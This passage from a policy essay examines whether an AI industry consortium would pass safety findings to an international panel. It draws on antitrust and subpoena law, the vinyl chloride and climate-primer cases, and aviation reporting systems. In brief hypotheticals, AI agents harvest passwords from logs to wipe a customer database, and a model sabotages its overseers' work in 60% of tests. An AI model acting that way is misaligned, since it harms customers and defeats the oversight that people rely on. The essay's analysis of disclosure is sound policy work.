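But the same protection can keep the agency from sharing the finding. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, so an institute that held pooled findings might need the FMF's consent to pass them to an international panel. The focus on custom also gives a consortium a reason to keep findings secret, because if it regularly published findings of a certain kind, it would find it harder to claim that it customarily kept them private.

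A panel that received findings directly would have to give up at least some confidentiality to make full use of them, because it exists to publish and readers will want to know the evidence behind its conclusions. United Nations files are in some ways safer than a government's, since FOIA applies only to US federal agencies and a treaty makes the UN's archives inviolable.

### Why lawyers may keep bad findings out of a pool

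FOIA covers only the government's files, but a subpoena can reach files held by a company or a consortium. If an AI agent destroyed a customer's data and the customer sued the developer, the customer's lawyers could demand relevant documents from the company and subpoena the FMF for its copies. Prosecutors, regulators and congressional committees can also issue subpoenas. A confidentiality agreement between the members wouldn't block a valid subpoena, although a judge could narrow the request or order the recipients to keep the documents private.

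The political risk rose in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party and its allies signaled that their oversight would include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. A pool that holds six companies' accounts of such incidents is an obvious target for that oversight.

Lawyers worry most that the documents would be evidence of what a company knew. Someone suing for negligence usually has to show that the company knew, or should have known, about the danger. Suppose one FMF member reports that its agents search log files for passwords. A second member reads the report and does nothing, and six months later its own agent uses a password it found that way to wipe a customer's database. The customer's lawyers can show that the second member had a warning. The first member's lawyers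 may therefore advise against sending such reports, and the second's may prefer not to receive them.

A subpoena could also reveal who supplied a finding, if the consortium's staff know. In the earlier invented example, a firm faced a 5% chance that somebody would trace its finding, and it shared because its cost of 15 was below its benefit of 20. Adding a separate 6% chance that a subpoena would reveal the source raises the overall chance to 10.7% and the cost to 20.7, so the firm no longer shares. A consortium that never learns the source, or soon deletes it, has no such information to hand over.

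Withholding a safety finding from a consortium protects a firm in court less than it seems, because a plaintiff can still demand the test results, engineers' messages and logs. The firm gains mainly because fewer people know what to ask for. To get more protection, its lawyers would have to discourage staff from writing the finding down at all, which would damage the firm's own safety work. Sharing can also help in court, since a company that warned its competitors and fixed the fault can argue that it took reasonable care.

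Companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident, partly to keep the results confidential under legal privilege, and a company that gives those results to competitors will usually lose that protection. The 2015 Act preserves privilege for the cyber information it covers. The Schiff-Banks bill has no clause on privilege, subpoenas or the use of shared findings in lawsuits. Its secrecy provision covers only the notices companies send to the Justice Department before a coordinated delay.

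Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, the error analyses that hospitals prepare for registered patient-safety organizations are privileged, so a plaintiff generally can't obtain them or use them in court, but the patient's medical records remain available. A similar law for AI could protect the copy of a finding that a developer gives a consortium, while leaving the developer's own logs open to anyone with a valid claim. It would also make it harder to show that a developer had ignored a warning.

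### Real bars and convenient reasons

The law forbids developers to exchange prices, and they can't safely agree on release dates without legal protection. Export controls may limit what technical detail can go abroad. In June 2026 they forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public temporarily, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). An agency that has promised confidentiality can't simply forward a finding to a panel.

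For most safety findings, though, one can read the legal obstacles in two ways. The sympathetic reading is that the lawyers are right to be cautious. A company that loses a private antitrust suit pays three times the damages, so a legal position that is probably right may still be too risky. The old guidelines are gone, the 2015 Act keeps expiring, and the September lawsuit shows how quickly plaintiffs can use public talk of cooperation as grounds for a complaint. Firms that want to share could reasonably hold back capability findings until someone with authority tells them what the law allows.

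On a skeptical reading, if AI firms withhold embarrassing findings about their own models, antitrust law is probably not the main reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchanged information about the copying of their models despite the antitrust uncertainty, because each stood to gain. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding contract to stress-test each other's commercial models. The firms' lawyers can evidently find a legal way to cooperate when the business wants one, and sharing embarrassing findings about a company's own model carries less antitrust risk than either project.

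Antitrust law also can't explain why a company would withhold its own findings from a panel. A panel doesn't compete with anyone, and reporting a company's own test results involves no agreement with its rivals. Fear of lawsuits could explain it, because a published finding can become evidence, but that fear applies to every disclosure a company makes, not just those made through consortia.

Under the two readings, members would behave differently if the law became clearer. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argued, in a statement released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), that companies able to coordinate on threats without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". If Congress passes the bill and members then start exchanging capability warnings, the lawyers' caution was genuine. The FMF can test this without waiting for Congress by asking the Justice Department for a business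 review letter that covers capability findings and their release to a panel.

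## How a consortium can hold back unwelcome findings

If a firm gives its consortium an unwelcome finding and the lawyers don't object to releasing it, the other members can still keep it from a panel without anyone lying or even deciding to hide it. A narrow definition, softened wording or a slow committee may be enough. The FMF hasn't published its rule for releasing pooled findings, so outsiders can't tell which of these its members could use.

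In the 1960s and 1970s, US producers of vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, studied its dangers together through their trade association, the Manufacturing Chemists Association (MCA). Lawsuits later made many of their minutes and memos public, which left an unusually full record of how a consortium can hold back unwelcome findings.

### Definitions, edits and averages

A consortium can keep its promise to publish while withholding findings that fall outside its definitions. In 1975 a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science accused the MCA of suppressing evidence that vinyl chloride causes cancer. In a letter to *Science* (1975), Albert Clark replied for the MCA that its rules required prompt public reporting of all data "developed under its auspices". But the evidence in dispute came from an Italian laboratory working with a group of European companies,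 so the MCA could withhold it without breaking its rule. The FMF's members could likewise report every "capability of concern" without disclosing near misses.

Even findings that fall within the definitions can change during drafting. In the 1960s, men who cleaned PVC reactors developed acroosteolysis, a painful disease that destroys bone in the fingers. The MCA paid the University of Michigan to study it. According to Soffritti, Sass and colleagues in *Vinyl chloride*, the researchers delivered a confidential report in early 1969. They warned that workers might not be safe at the industry's limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) of vinyl chloride in the air, and recommended enough ventilation to get below 50 ppm.

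The MCA's Occupational Health Committee refused, by seven votes to three, to accept the report as written. It then unanimously accepted a version that stated that the cause of the disease was unknown and mentioned 50 ppm only as an index of adequate ventilation. The researchers' 1971 article left out their doubts about the 500 ppm limit. None of this required changing a measurement. A panel relying on published research would have cited the article without knowing about those doubts.

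Averaging can also hide a finding. The MCA hired a consulting firm, Tabershaw-Cooper, to compare deaths among vinyl chloride workers with deaths among American men in general. The firm reported that the workers' overall death rate was 75% of the expected rate and that no single cause of death was significantly more common among them. But people too ill to work raise the death rate of the general population, so a group of workers nearly always looks healthy by comparison. The study also included people hired only a year or two earlier, too recently for a cancer caused by the exposure to appear. Joseph Wagoner, an independent investigator, counted only workers with more than 15 years of exposure and found 57% more cancer deaths than expected.

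The Tabershaw-Cooper report did mention that several cancers were more common among the most exposed workers, so a careful reader could have found the warning. Some of the missing data had a simpler cause. Several companies did not want the researchers to contact their former employees directly, according to an October 1973 progress report quoted in a collection of industry documents from PBS's *The Program*.

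An AI consortium could produce the same effect by averaging its members' results. If one member's model sabotages its overseers' work in 60% of tests and the other five models each do so in 2% (these numbers are also invented), the average is about 12%. None of the six models has a rate close to that, and it is only a fifth of the 60% rate, which matters most.

### The arithmetic of a veto

The release rule sets who must agree before a finding leaves the pool. Suppose a hypothetical consortium has six members, and each independently agrees to release an alarming finding with probability 0.8. If all six must agree, the finding passes only 26% of the time (0.8⁶), even though each member is usually willing to release it. If four votes are enough, it passes 90% of the time. If the consortium has twelve members and all must agree, it passes 7% of the time.

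A panel also misses the findings that firms never give the consortium. Suppose firms would publish 10% of their alarming findings if there were no consortium, but with one they give it 70% and leave publication to it.

| Arrangement | Alarming findings that enter the pool | Share of those that the members release | Share of all alarming findings that a panel sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consortium | – | – | 10% |
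| Six members, all must agree | 70% | 26% | 18% |
| Six members, four must agree | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| Twelve members, all must agree | 70% | 7% | 5% |

With six members, the panel gains under either rule. With twelve members who each have a veto, the panel would do better without the consortium, even if firms gave the pool everything, because the figure would be 7% with the consortium and 10% without it. The FMF hopes to bring in more companies, so a rule that works tolerably for six could fail as membership grows, even if the rule stays the same.

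Firms may share less with a pool that releases more, as the security company that broke with CERT did. Under the four-vote rule, the panel still sees more than it would without a consortium as long as at least about 11% of alarming findings enter the pool, compared with about 38% under unanimity.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that members decide independently. If the six always thought alike, either rule would pass 80% of findings, because there would in effect be one voter. Members are most likely to think alike about a finding that threatens all their products. If each accepted such a finding with a probability of only 0.3, the four-vote rule would pass just 7%. A majority rule stops a single firm from blocking a finding, but it doesn't help when most of the industry wants the finding blocked. On the chemical makers' committee, for example, seven of the ten voters rejected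 the Michigan report.

For many AI findings, though, one firm has much more to lose than the others. Suppose the firm whose model failed agrees to release a finding 30% of the time and each of the other five does so 95% of the time. A unanimity rule would then allow the release of 23% of findings, and the four-vote rule 98%. Requiring only the contributor's permission, in this case the affected firm's, would allow 30%. That rule would therefore hold back nearly as many of the findings a panel most needs as a unanimity rule would.

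Members who object to a finding can delay it by asking for another draft. If a six-member consortium reconsiders the finding at each meeting, and each member independently has a 0.8 chance of approving it each time, unanimous approval takes an average of 3.8 meetings, or almost a year if meetings are quarterly. If four votes are enough, approval takes an average of 1.1 meetings. An AI panel that reports annually could miss a finding delayed by the unanimity rule.

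A veto also distorts the mix of findings that reaches the panel. Suppose the pool holds ten alarming findings and ten reassuring ones, and each member has a just over 98% chance of accepting a reassuring finding, so that 90% of those pass a unanimous vote. On average the panel receives 2.6 alarming findings and 9 reassuring ones, so about 23% of the findings it receives are alarming, compared with half of the pool. Under the four-vote rule, nearly all the reassuring findings and nine of the alarming ones pass, and the alarming share is 47%.

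Every finding the panel receives in this example is true, so checking each one would not reveal the distortion. If the panel knew the two pass rates, it could correct for the distortion by dividing the 2.6 by 26% and the 9 by 90%. A panel that doesn't know the rates and treats the released findings as a fair sample might be more confident and less accurate than one that received nothing.

### What silence tells a panel

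In theory, outsiders should be able to defeat this kind of withholding by assuming the worst of anyone who keeps quiet. The economists Asseyer and Weksler trace this argument, known as unraveling, to several papers, including one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, both from 1981.

Suppose every firm has tested its model and received a safety score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and anyone can verify a published score. If no firm publishes, outsiders assume that each has the average score of 50, so every firm above 50 gains by publishing. Outsiders then know that the silent firms scored below 50 and assume they average 25, so firms between 25 and 50 publish too. This continues until every firm except the lowest scorer has a reason to publish, and outsiders treat silence as a score of 0.

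If this worked for AI safety evidence, a panel would hardly need access to the pool. It could announce that it would treat any unreported test as a failure, and firms with decent results would publish quickly.

The argument depends on outsiders knowing that the firm has a score to hide. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, showed in 1985 that firms can continue to withhold bad news when outsiders don't know whether they have any. Suppose each firm in the example has only a 50% chance of having run the test. A silent firm may be hiding a bad score, or it may have nothing to report. Outsiders who reason correctly estimate a silent firm's score at about 41, so every firm that scored lower stays silent and benefits from their uncertainty. Only about 29% of the silent firms are hiding a score, so a panel that assumed the worst would usually be wrong. If outsiders were 90% sure that each firm had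 run the test, the score below which firms stay silent would fall to about 24, and far fewer bad scores would stay hidden.

Outsiders often don't know what safety evidence an AI company has. A panel may know that a company tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, because the company promises this in its safety policy, but have no way of knowing whether the company's monitoring software blocked a coding agent on a given day.

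A consortium can further weaken unraveling, the process in which firms disclose their findings because others would take silence as a bad sign. A firm can truthfully say it has shared its findings with the consortium whether they are good or terrible, so the statement doesn't distinguish a safe firm from an unsafe one. And when the consortium says nothing, suspicion doesn't fall on any single member.

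How much a panel can learn from that silence depends on the release rule. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 50% chance that the pool holds an alarming finding. If release takes four votes out of six and the consortium releases nothing, that chance drops to 9%. If release takes all six votes, it drops only to 42%, because at least one member would probably have blocked the finding. A panel that doesn't know the rule can't tell which number applies.

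Even an intermediary that reports findings may choose to reveal very little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied certifiers, which examine sellers' products and decide what to tell buyers. He found that in a broad class of settings, a certifier without competitors does best to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard.

For example, suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and buyers pay what they think a product is worth. If the certifier gives every seller the same pass, and buyers assume the worst of anyone without one, each seller will pay up to 50 for it, the average quality. If the certifier instead publishes exact scores for a flat fee, weaker sellers won't buy, and it can earn at most an average of 12.5 per seller, a quarter as much. Real certifiers often withhold exact scores. *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper, cites Underwriters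 Laboratories, which typically gives products a pass or fail and keeps the exact test results confidential.

The FMF doesn't sell certificates, so the result doesn't apply to it directly, but its membership requirements work a little like a pass mark. The public learns that a company builds frontier models and acknowledges their risks, but not how well it manages them. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, which suggests that independent testers such as FAR.AI may do more to get evidence disclosed than appeals to the consortium.

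A certifier that reveals almost nothing also works less well when quality depends on effort, as safety does. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that the certifier then has to reveal something, or producers have no incentive to improve. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier raises quality in such a market, though not as much as full information would. So a consortium that tells the public very little could still make its members' models safer than they would be without it, while leaving a panel poorly informed.

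### The secrecy agreement of 1972

By 1972 the chemical makers were worried about cancer, a more serious problem than bone disease. In May 1970 an Italian company doctor, P. L. Viola, had reported tumors in rats that breathed 30,000 ppm of vinyl chloride. A group of European producers then backed a much larger series of experiments near Bologna under Cesare Maltoni. The US producers were planning tests of their own and wanted to see the European results first.

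The Europeans agreed to share their data on condition that it be kept secret. Johnson (1972), an official of the MCA, explained the terms to the companies' vinyl chloride task group in a memo dated October 19. Only the listed members could receive the data, and they should feel "honor bound" to keep it inside their own companies until they had formal permission to release it. They couldn't discuss it in other MCA meetings, even those of the Occupational Health Committee.

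The task group met in Washington on November 14. Maltoni's team had found cancers in animals that breathed 250 ppm, half the legal limit for US workers at the time. According to Soffritti and colleagues, the representative of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the British company that collected the signed agreements, insisted that everyone clear the tables of notepaper before he would speak.

The companies responded to the finding almost at once. Vinyl chloride was also a propellant in aerosol cans, and minutes from January 1973 show the producers weighing the small value of that market against "unlimited potential for product liability claims". They considered leaving the market, but worried that discouraging this use too insistently would draw "undue and premature attention" to the danger for workers. By July, Dow and Ethyl had stopped selling vinyl chloride for aerosols. The pool had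 helped its members reduce a risk, as the FMF says a pool should, but they reduced their own legal risk first, while the people working in PVC plants still didn't know about the finding.

Secrecy also made some companies uneasy. In January 1973 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency that researches workplace hazards, asked for information on vinyl chloride. A letter to an executive at Conoco Chemicals in March mentioned a "moral obligation not to withhold from the Government significant information". On May 21 an MCA document set out a compromise under which the industry should not bring up the European project but could not deny knowing about it if asked. Ten days later a Union Carbide employee warned in an internal note that an MCA letter could look like evidence of an "illegal conspiracy by industry" if the information never reached the government.

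Five representatives of the producers and the MCA met NIOSH on July 17, 1973. Soffritti and colleagues, following the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, write that nobody mentioned the evidence of cancer at 250 ppm. But Best (1973), who attended for the MCA and circulated confidential notes within days, wrote that David Duffield of ICI told a NIOSH official who asked about the results that tumors had appeared at levels as low as 250 ppm. According to Best, Duffield had first said that the European program had "produced some tumors" but no firm conclusions, and that there was so far no reason to suspect a threat to human health.

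The government's side disputed this. A 1974 review found that NIOSH's notes and recollections did not confirm that anyone had given the figure, and William Lloyd wrote that, as far as he could determine, no NIOSH representative had known of the findings before January 22, 1974. Best's notes are the strongest evidence that Duffield gave the figure, because he wrote them at the time and for insiders, but those insiders had just heard talk of conspiracy and had reason to want such a record. The notes also match the line agreed in May, since the number came out only when somebody asked, and they record nothing about which organs had developed cancer. A Union Carbide memo two days after the meeting reported that the chances of "precipitous action" by NIOSH had "materially lessened".

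A puzzled NIOSH official, Keith Jacobson, came close to discovering the rest. He mentioned at the meeting that someone had phoned to ask why they could no longer buy vinyl chloride for aerosols. A panel can sometimes notice a similar sign when several companies change their products at about the same time without explaining why.

On January 22, 1974, fourteen months after the Washington meeting, the tire and plastics company B. F. Goodrich told the authorities that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer. The news forced the government to act, and regulators cut the legal limit from 500 ppm to 50 in April and to 1 later that year.

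It is hard to say how much sooner they would have acted if the companies had spoken up. Clark claimed in his letter that US government scientists already knew of the results in early 1973. Maltoni had shown a table of them that April at a conference in Bologna attended by an official of the US National Cancer Institute. The official thought the work should go to a review panel of the World Health Organization's cancer agency, but the panel considered the data preliminary and put off its definitive review until its next meeting. Releasing evidence doesn't guarantee that a panel will use it, especially when the panel insists on finished research.

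Clark also argued that the secrecy agreement resembled terms that research sponsors commonly accept. In his reply, John Edsall, the Harvard biologist who had written up the committee's accusation, conceded some errors but stood by his main point that "extremely ominous" results in animals had caused no great alarm until factory workers began to die.

Clark wrote in his defense that the MCA asked the Europeans on April 17, 1973, to present the results to governments jointly, and that the Europeans "readily agreed". This is awkward for the companies. If it is true, the European veto was never the main obstacle, and the Americans had known of the cancers for five months before they asked.

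### The companies' historian

Most modern accounts of the case rely on Markowitz and Rosner's 2002 book *Deceit and Denial*. Markowitz later appeared as an expert witness for a chemical worker with liver cancer who was suing several companies. In response, the companies commissioned a 41-page critique of the book from Philip Scranton, a business historian at Rutgers University.

According to The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History*, Scranton argued in his critique that the authors had repeatedly violated the American Historical Association's professional standards. He objected that they knew who was reviewing their manuscript and had suggested some of the reviewers. He also accused them of selective quotation, one-sided advocacy, and writing about "the industry" when there were only individual companies. The article, which sides firmly with the authors, replies that university presses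 commonly ask authors to suggest reviewers, that this book had eight reviewers instead of the usual two or three, and that the companies had formed an association that claimed to speak for the industry. Roy Rosenzweig, then the historical association's vice president for research, said he saw no violation of its standards.

Markowitz and Rosner replied in *The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians*, published by History News Network. They compared Scranton's arguments with those historians had made for tobacco companies, in which every gap in the evidence becomes a reason a company had no duty to speak. They also promised to put the critique, their response and the underlying documents online so that other scholars could judge.

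The charge of unethical reviewing looks weak, and it has no bearing on what the companies knew in 1973. Scranton's complaint about "the industry" is stronger, because the documents show that the companies disagreed. Some worried about their moral or legal position, while others hoped to refute the European results. The documents are also less clear about the July 1973 meeting than the historians' version is. Neither point undermines the central facts, because Johnson's memo sets out the secrecy terms in the association's own words and Clark admitted in print that the agreement existed.

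### A primer without its rebuttal

The Global Climate Coalition was a lobby group with members from the car, oil, mining, manufacturing and electricity industries. Its scientific advisers sat on a Science and Technology Assessment Committee. In December 1995 one of the committee's chairs, Lenny Bernstein of Mobil, drafted a primer on climate change in response to the second assessment by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

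According to Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*, the draft acknowledged the scientific consensus that human activity was warming the planet. It also pointed out remaining uncertainties that companies could emphasize, but one section rebutted each of the "contrarian theories", the alternative explanations of warming that skeptics favored. Climate Investigations Center's *The Voice of Industry* reports that the committee removed that section before publication.

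The coalition had promoted such theories. Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition Denial and Delay* (2019) describes them as commonplace in the coalition's early publications. The coalition's advisers told its members, but not its readers, that the theories were wrong.

Unlike in the chemical industry case, the primer contained no secret measurements, and the IPCC already had the science. But outsiders didn't know that scientists working for oil companies agreed with the IPCC on this point. Their agreement would have been persuasive because it went against their employers' interests. Something similar could happen in an AI consortium if its members' researchers drafted a paper that rejected a popular argument for why models are safe, and reviewers cut only that passage.

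The comparison with the FMF is limited because the coalition existed to oppose regulation, while the FMF has a policy against lobbying. The sources are also mostly critics of the oil industry. Climate Files calls the cut deliberate, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Climate Deception Dossiers* (2015) devotes a chapter of its collection on corporate deception to the primer. Still, the cut section contradicted what the coalition had been telling the public, so the ordinary reasons committees cut sections, such as length, are not a very convincing explanation.

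### Evidence that arrives through lawsuits

Both sets of documents became public through lawsuits. The climate primer emerged in two cases about vehicle emissions, and the New York Times reported on it in 2009, fourteen years after Bernstein wrote it. The vinyl chloride papers came from Billy Baggett, a Louisiana lawyer who sued thirty companies and their association on behalf of one worker's widow. The companies sent him hundreds of thousands of documents, apparently hoping to overwhelm him. Markowitz and Rosner went through the papers in the 1990s, and Rosner told PBS he thought the companies never expected anyone to see them.

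*The Trials and Tribulations of Two Historians* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2009) says that historians would never have seen similar papers from the lead industry without the court cases. Such cases are a poor guide to how often consortia withhold findings, because a lawsuit needs an injured person, a cause that a court will accept and a defendant with money. A consortium that passed on bad news promptly would therefore rarely appear in court, and neither would one that hid a finding that never led to a traceable injury.

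Suppose 20 out of 100 consortia withheld something serious and courts exposed five of them. The public would know about only those five, just as it would if the other 15 had withheld nothing. The famous cases therefore fit a withholding rate of 5% as well as one of 20% or 50%.

The quoted documents are a selection too. Plaintiffs' lawyers look for sentences that will impress a jury, and PBS's collection gives only a line or two from most papers. Reading more of a document can change the interpretation, as it does with Best's notes on the meeting with NIOSH. The cases are better evidence of how withholding works than of how common it is. Lawsuits are also slow. If papers about today's AI models surfaced after fourteen years, they would describe systems that nobody had used for a decade.

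## How aviation and nuclear power pass pooled evidence on

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum names aviation and nuclear energy as industries with useful lessons for AI, but it doesn't describe what either one does. Both pool evidence about near misses and pass some of it on, though to different people and on different terms. In US aviation, for example, anyone can search many of the confidential safety reports online, with the names removed.

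### Pilots' reports to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) notes that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, which had no channel for warning other airlines. Linda Connell, who later directed NASA's reporting system, told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also heard about the near miss but didn't know what to do with the information.

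The FAA set up its own reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The pilots' union said the agency that punishes pilots could not also collect reports of their mistakes, and proposed that NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, collect them instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants the immunity, and NASA runs it.

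Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can all report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to the *ASRS Program Briefing*, the system received about 400 reports a month at first. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,800 a month, bringing the total to 2,068,784 by the end of that year.

A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it can avoid punishment. The FAA may still find that the pilot committed a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the license if four conditions hold:

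- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days.

The last condition seems to conflict with NASA's promise not to keep a record of who reported, so NASA gives the only proof to the reporter. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and if it describes a serious hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it. The analysts may also phone the reporter with questions. They then detach the strip with the name, address and date stamp, return it to the reporter, and destroy the originals. After that, a subpoena to NASA would not reveal the source, because NASA no longer knows it. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

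NASA can't order anyone to act, but it had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023. After one of them, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. In an interview with NBAA (2012), the business aviation association, Connell also credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential talk and tasks during critical parts of a flight.

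The reports NASA receives can't show how often incidents occur. Their number fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but that doesn't mean flying became 39% safer, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. A rise in reports could mean more danger or more willingness to report.

For a panel, the most useful feature is that no airline has a veto. Individuals file the reports, so findings don't have to pass an airline's lawyers and press staff first. NASA's analysts still choose which reports to code in full for the public database, but they have no product to protect.

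### Flight data at MITRE

Airliners also record their own movements, and the airline owns the data. In the late 1990s, airlines ran voluntary programs to analyze this data for warning signs such as unusually steep descents. The airlines and pilots' unions told the FAA that they would not continue unless it promised in a regulation not to use the data against them. Congress told the agency to write that regulation, and the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) sets out the terms.

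The FAA gave up the right to use the data in enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts. To get this protection, an airline must have the FAA approve its program, tell the agency about each corrective action it takes, and submit aggregate data, such as the average rate of descent on approach for each aircraft type at each airport. The airline keeps the data on individual flights. If it ignores a problem that its data reveal, the FAA can withdraw approval, and the airline loses protection for data it collects afterwards. An airline can also run a program without approval, but it gets no protection.

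In 2007 the FAA and the industry began pooling such data across airlines in a program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit that runs a federally funded research center, holds the data. FAA (2020) reports that participants were unwilling to share sensitive data until they and MITRE had agreed on rules for protecting it and removing names. By the time of that report, the pool had grown from fewer than one million flight records to over 31 million, and it also held 500,000 safety reports.

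The published terms of ASIAS divide control of the data among airlines, MITRE and a board. Each airline still owns the data it submits, and no other participant can look at it directly. MITRE can see and analyze the data but doesn't choose the questions. The board, which includes the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, approves every study. According to ASIAS's *About*, a joint government and industry group, the United States Aerospace Safety Team, now oversees the integrity and relevance of each analysis. Airlines therefore have a say in what the pool releases, but they share it with a regulator and pilots.

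Airlines also get an industry benchmark in return. Rosenkrans (2008) notes that before ASIAS they had no robust way to compare their safety record with one. In the earlier inequality, the benchmark raises *B*, the value of what a firm receives. MITRE lowers *a*, the chance that someone traces a finding, and the FAA's promise lowers *L*, the loss if that happens.

The studies have led to changes. One began with a rise in false or excessive ground-collision alarms in Northern California, and its method was then used to find other places in the country with the same problem. The FAA had completed seven such studies by January 2013. Aviation Week's undated article *What ASIAS Has Wrought* counts 19 safety measures that came from the pooled data. A United Airlines executive quoted by the FAA said one set of measures was the first the industry's safety team had approved against a risk that had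 not already caused a fatal accident.

### What the inspectors don't see

FAA inspectors who oversee the airlines can't use the confidential part of the pool. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General surveyed inspectors and analysts for its 2013 audit, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*. Of the 292 who knew something about ASIAS, the pooled data system, 216 (74%) said that national trends from the confidential data would improve oversight. They wanted to know whether a problem at one airline might also exist at the one they oversaw.

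National trends are much less sensitive than one airline's records. The FAA had said that in 2010 it would give them to the headquarters staff who write inspection guidance, but it later moved the date to December 2015. DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still had no access to these trends, when the pool covered 41 airlines and 99% of air carrier operations.

This gap may reflect the FAA's fear that any loosening would drive out airlines, which had joined on the understanding that inspectors would not use the data. But an industry-wide trend does not identify anyone, and after more than ten years it is hard to see what the delay still protected. A confidentiality rule that people needed in order to start sharing can persist where it does little good. An AI panel that accepted strict terms to get its first findings might find those terms just as hard to relax.

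The participation rate also overstated how much flight data ASIAS had. In 2013 it received some kind of voluntary safety data for 95% of airline operations, but flight data for only about 41%. MITRE said that missing airlines and aircraft types limited ASIAS more than the number of flights did. The FMF's pool has a similar weakness, since more findings from its six members would still not cover xAI's models.

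### Sixty-seven deaths and the data beforehand

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, found that several databases had contained evidence of the danger. Homendy (2026) presented the analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

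| Source | Period | What it recorded near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports in ASIAS | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes |
| Cockpit collision alarms | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
| FAA radar-based risk system | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 encounters a month within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically |

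Many of the encounters in the last row were probably routine for such crowded airspace, so they don't amount to 390 near collisions. But the risk system also produced 874 reports of possible problems around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the reports as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls.

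ASIAS had access to the radar data on encounters and to the collision alarms, but did not actively monitor either. The airline belonged to ASIAS and reviewed its own pilots' reports, but it couldn't see the radar data. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS. Helicopter pilots often never learned that they had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit, and one operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

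The regulator held much of the evidence itself but failed to ask the right question about it. No member had screened out bad news. The NTSB included the failure to review available data regularly in its finding on the probable cause. Similarly, a complete copy of the FMF's pool would be of little use to an AI panel without staff to analyze it and the right to ask follow-up questions. A right to request a specific analysis might be more useful, and firms could grant it without handing over the records.

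There was also no agreed definition of a close encounter, and ASIAS's first estimates of them conflicted with later ones, according to Price (2026) in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to write an objective definition, create a public database of encounters and their locations, and promptly notify those involved. After a failure of analysis, the investigators wanted more people to be able to examine the data.

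The NTSB could reconstruct all this because it has a legal mandate to investigate and does not help run the airspace. If a consortium reviewed a similar failure itself, the reviewers would have to be the people who had missed it.

### From the national pool to the international level

International bodies get much less than MITRE does. ASIAS has shared its definitions of safety measures and some aggregate results, without names, with regional safety groups for the Americas and for Asia and the Pacific. These groups belong to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency through which governments agree on aviation standards. The method of voluntary reporting has spread more widely than the findings. ICAO's standards cover how member states should set up voluntary incident reporting, and NASA lists systems modeled on its own reporting system in countries such as Britain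 (1982), Canada (1985) and Brazil (1997).

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, is the closest counterpart in aviation to the FMF. It collects flight data and incident reports from airlines, removes the names, and gives the participants benchmarks. In 2010 IATA, ICAO, the US government and the European Commission agreed to exchange safety information. AI has no such formal agreement between an industry association and an intergovernmental body like ICAO. The agreement's best-known product is a common method of counting accidents and a shared accident rate. This is useful, but airline accidents are public anyway, so firms didn't have to release anything they would have preferred to keep private.

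IATA also audits airlines. It publishes the names of the airlines on its audit register but not the audit reports, which an outsider normally needs the airline's permission to see. Much like the pass mark in Lizzeri's model, the register shows passengers that an airline met a standard but not by how much.

ICAO can manage with aggregate data because national regulators have the legal authority to question an airline if the data look alarming. The UN's AI panel would have nobody it could send to question a developer about alarming data.

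### Nuclear power and the fear of one accident

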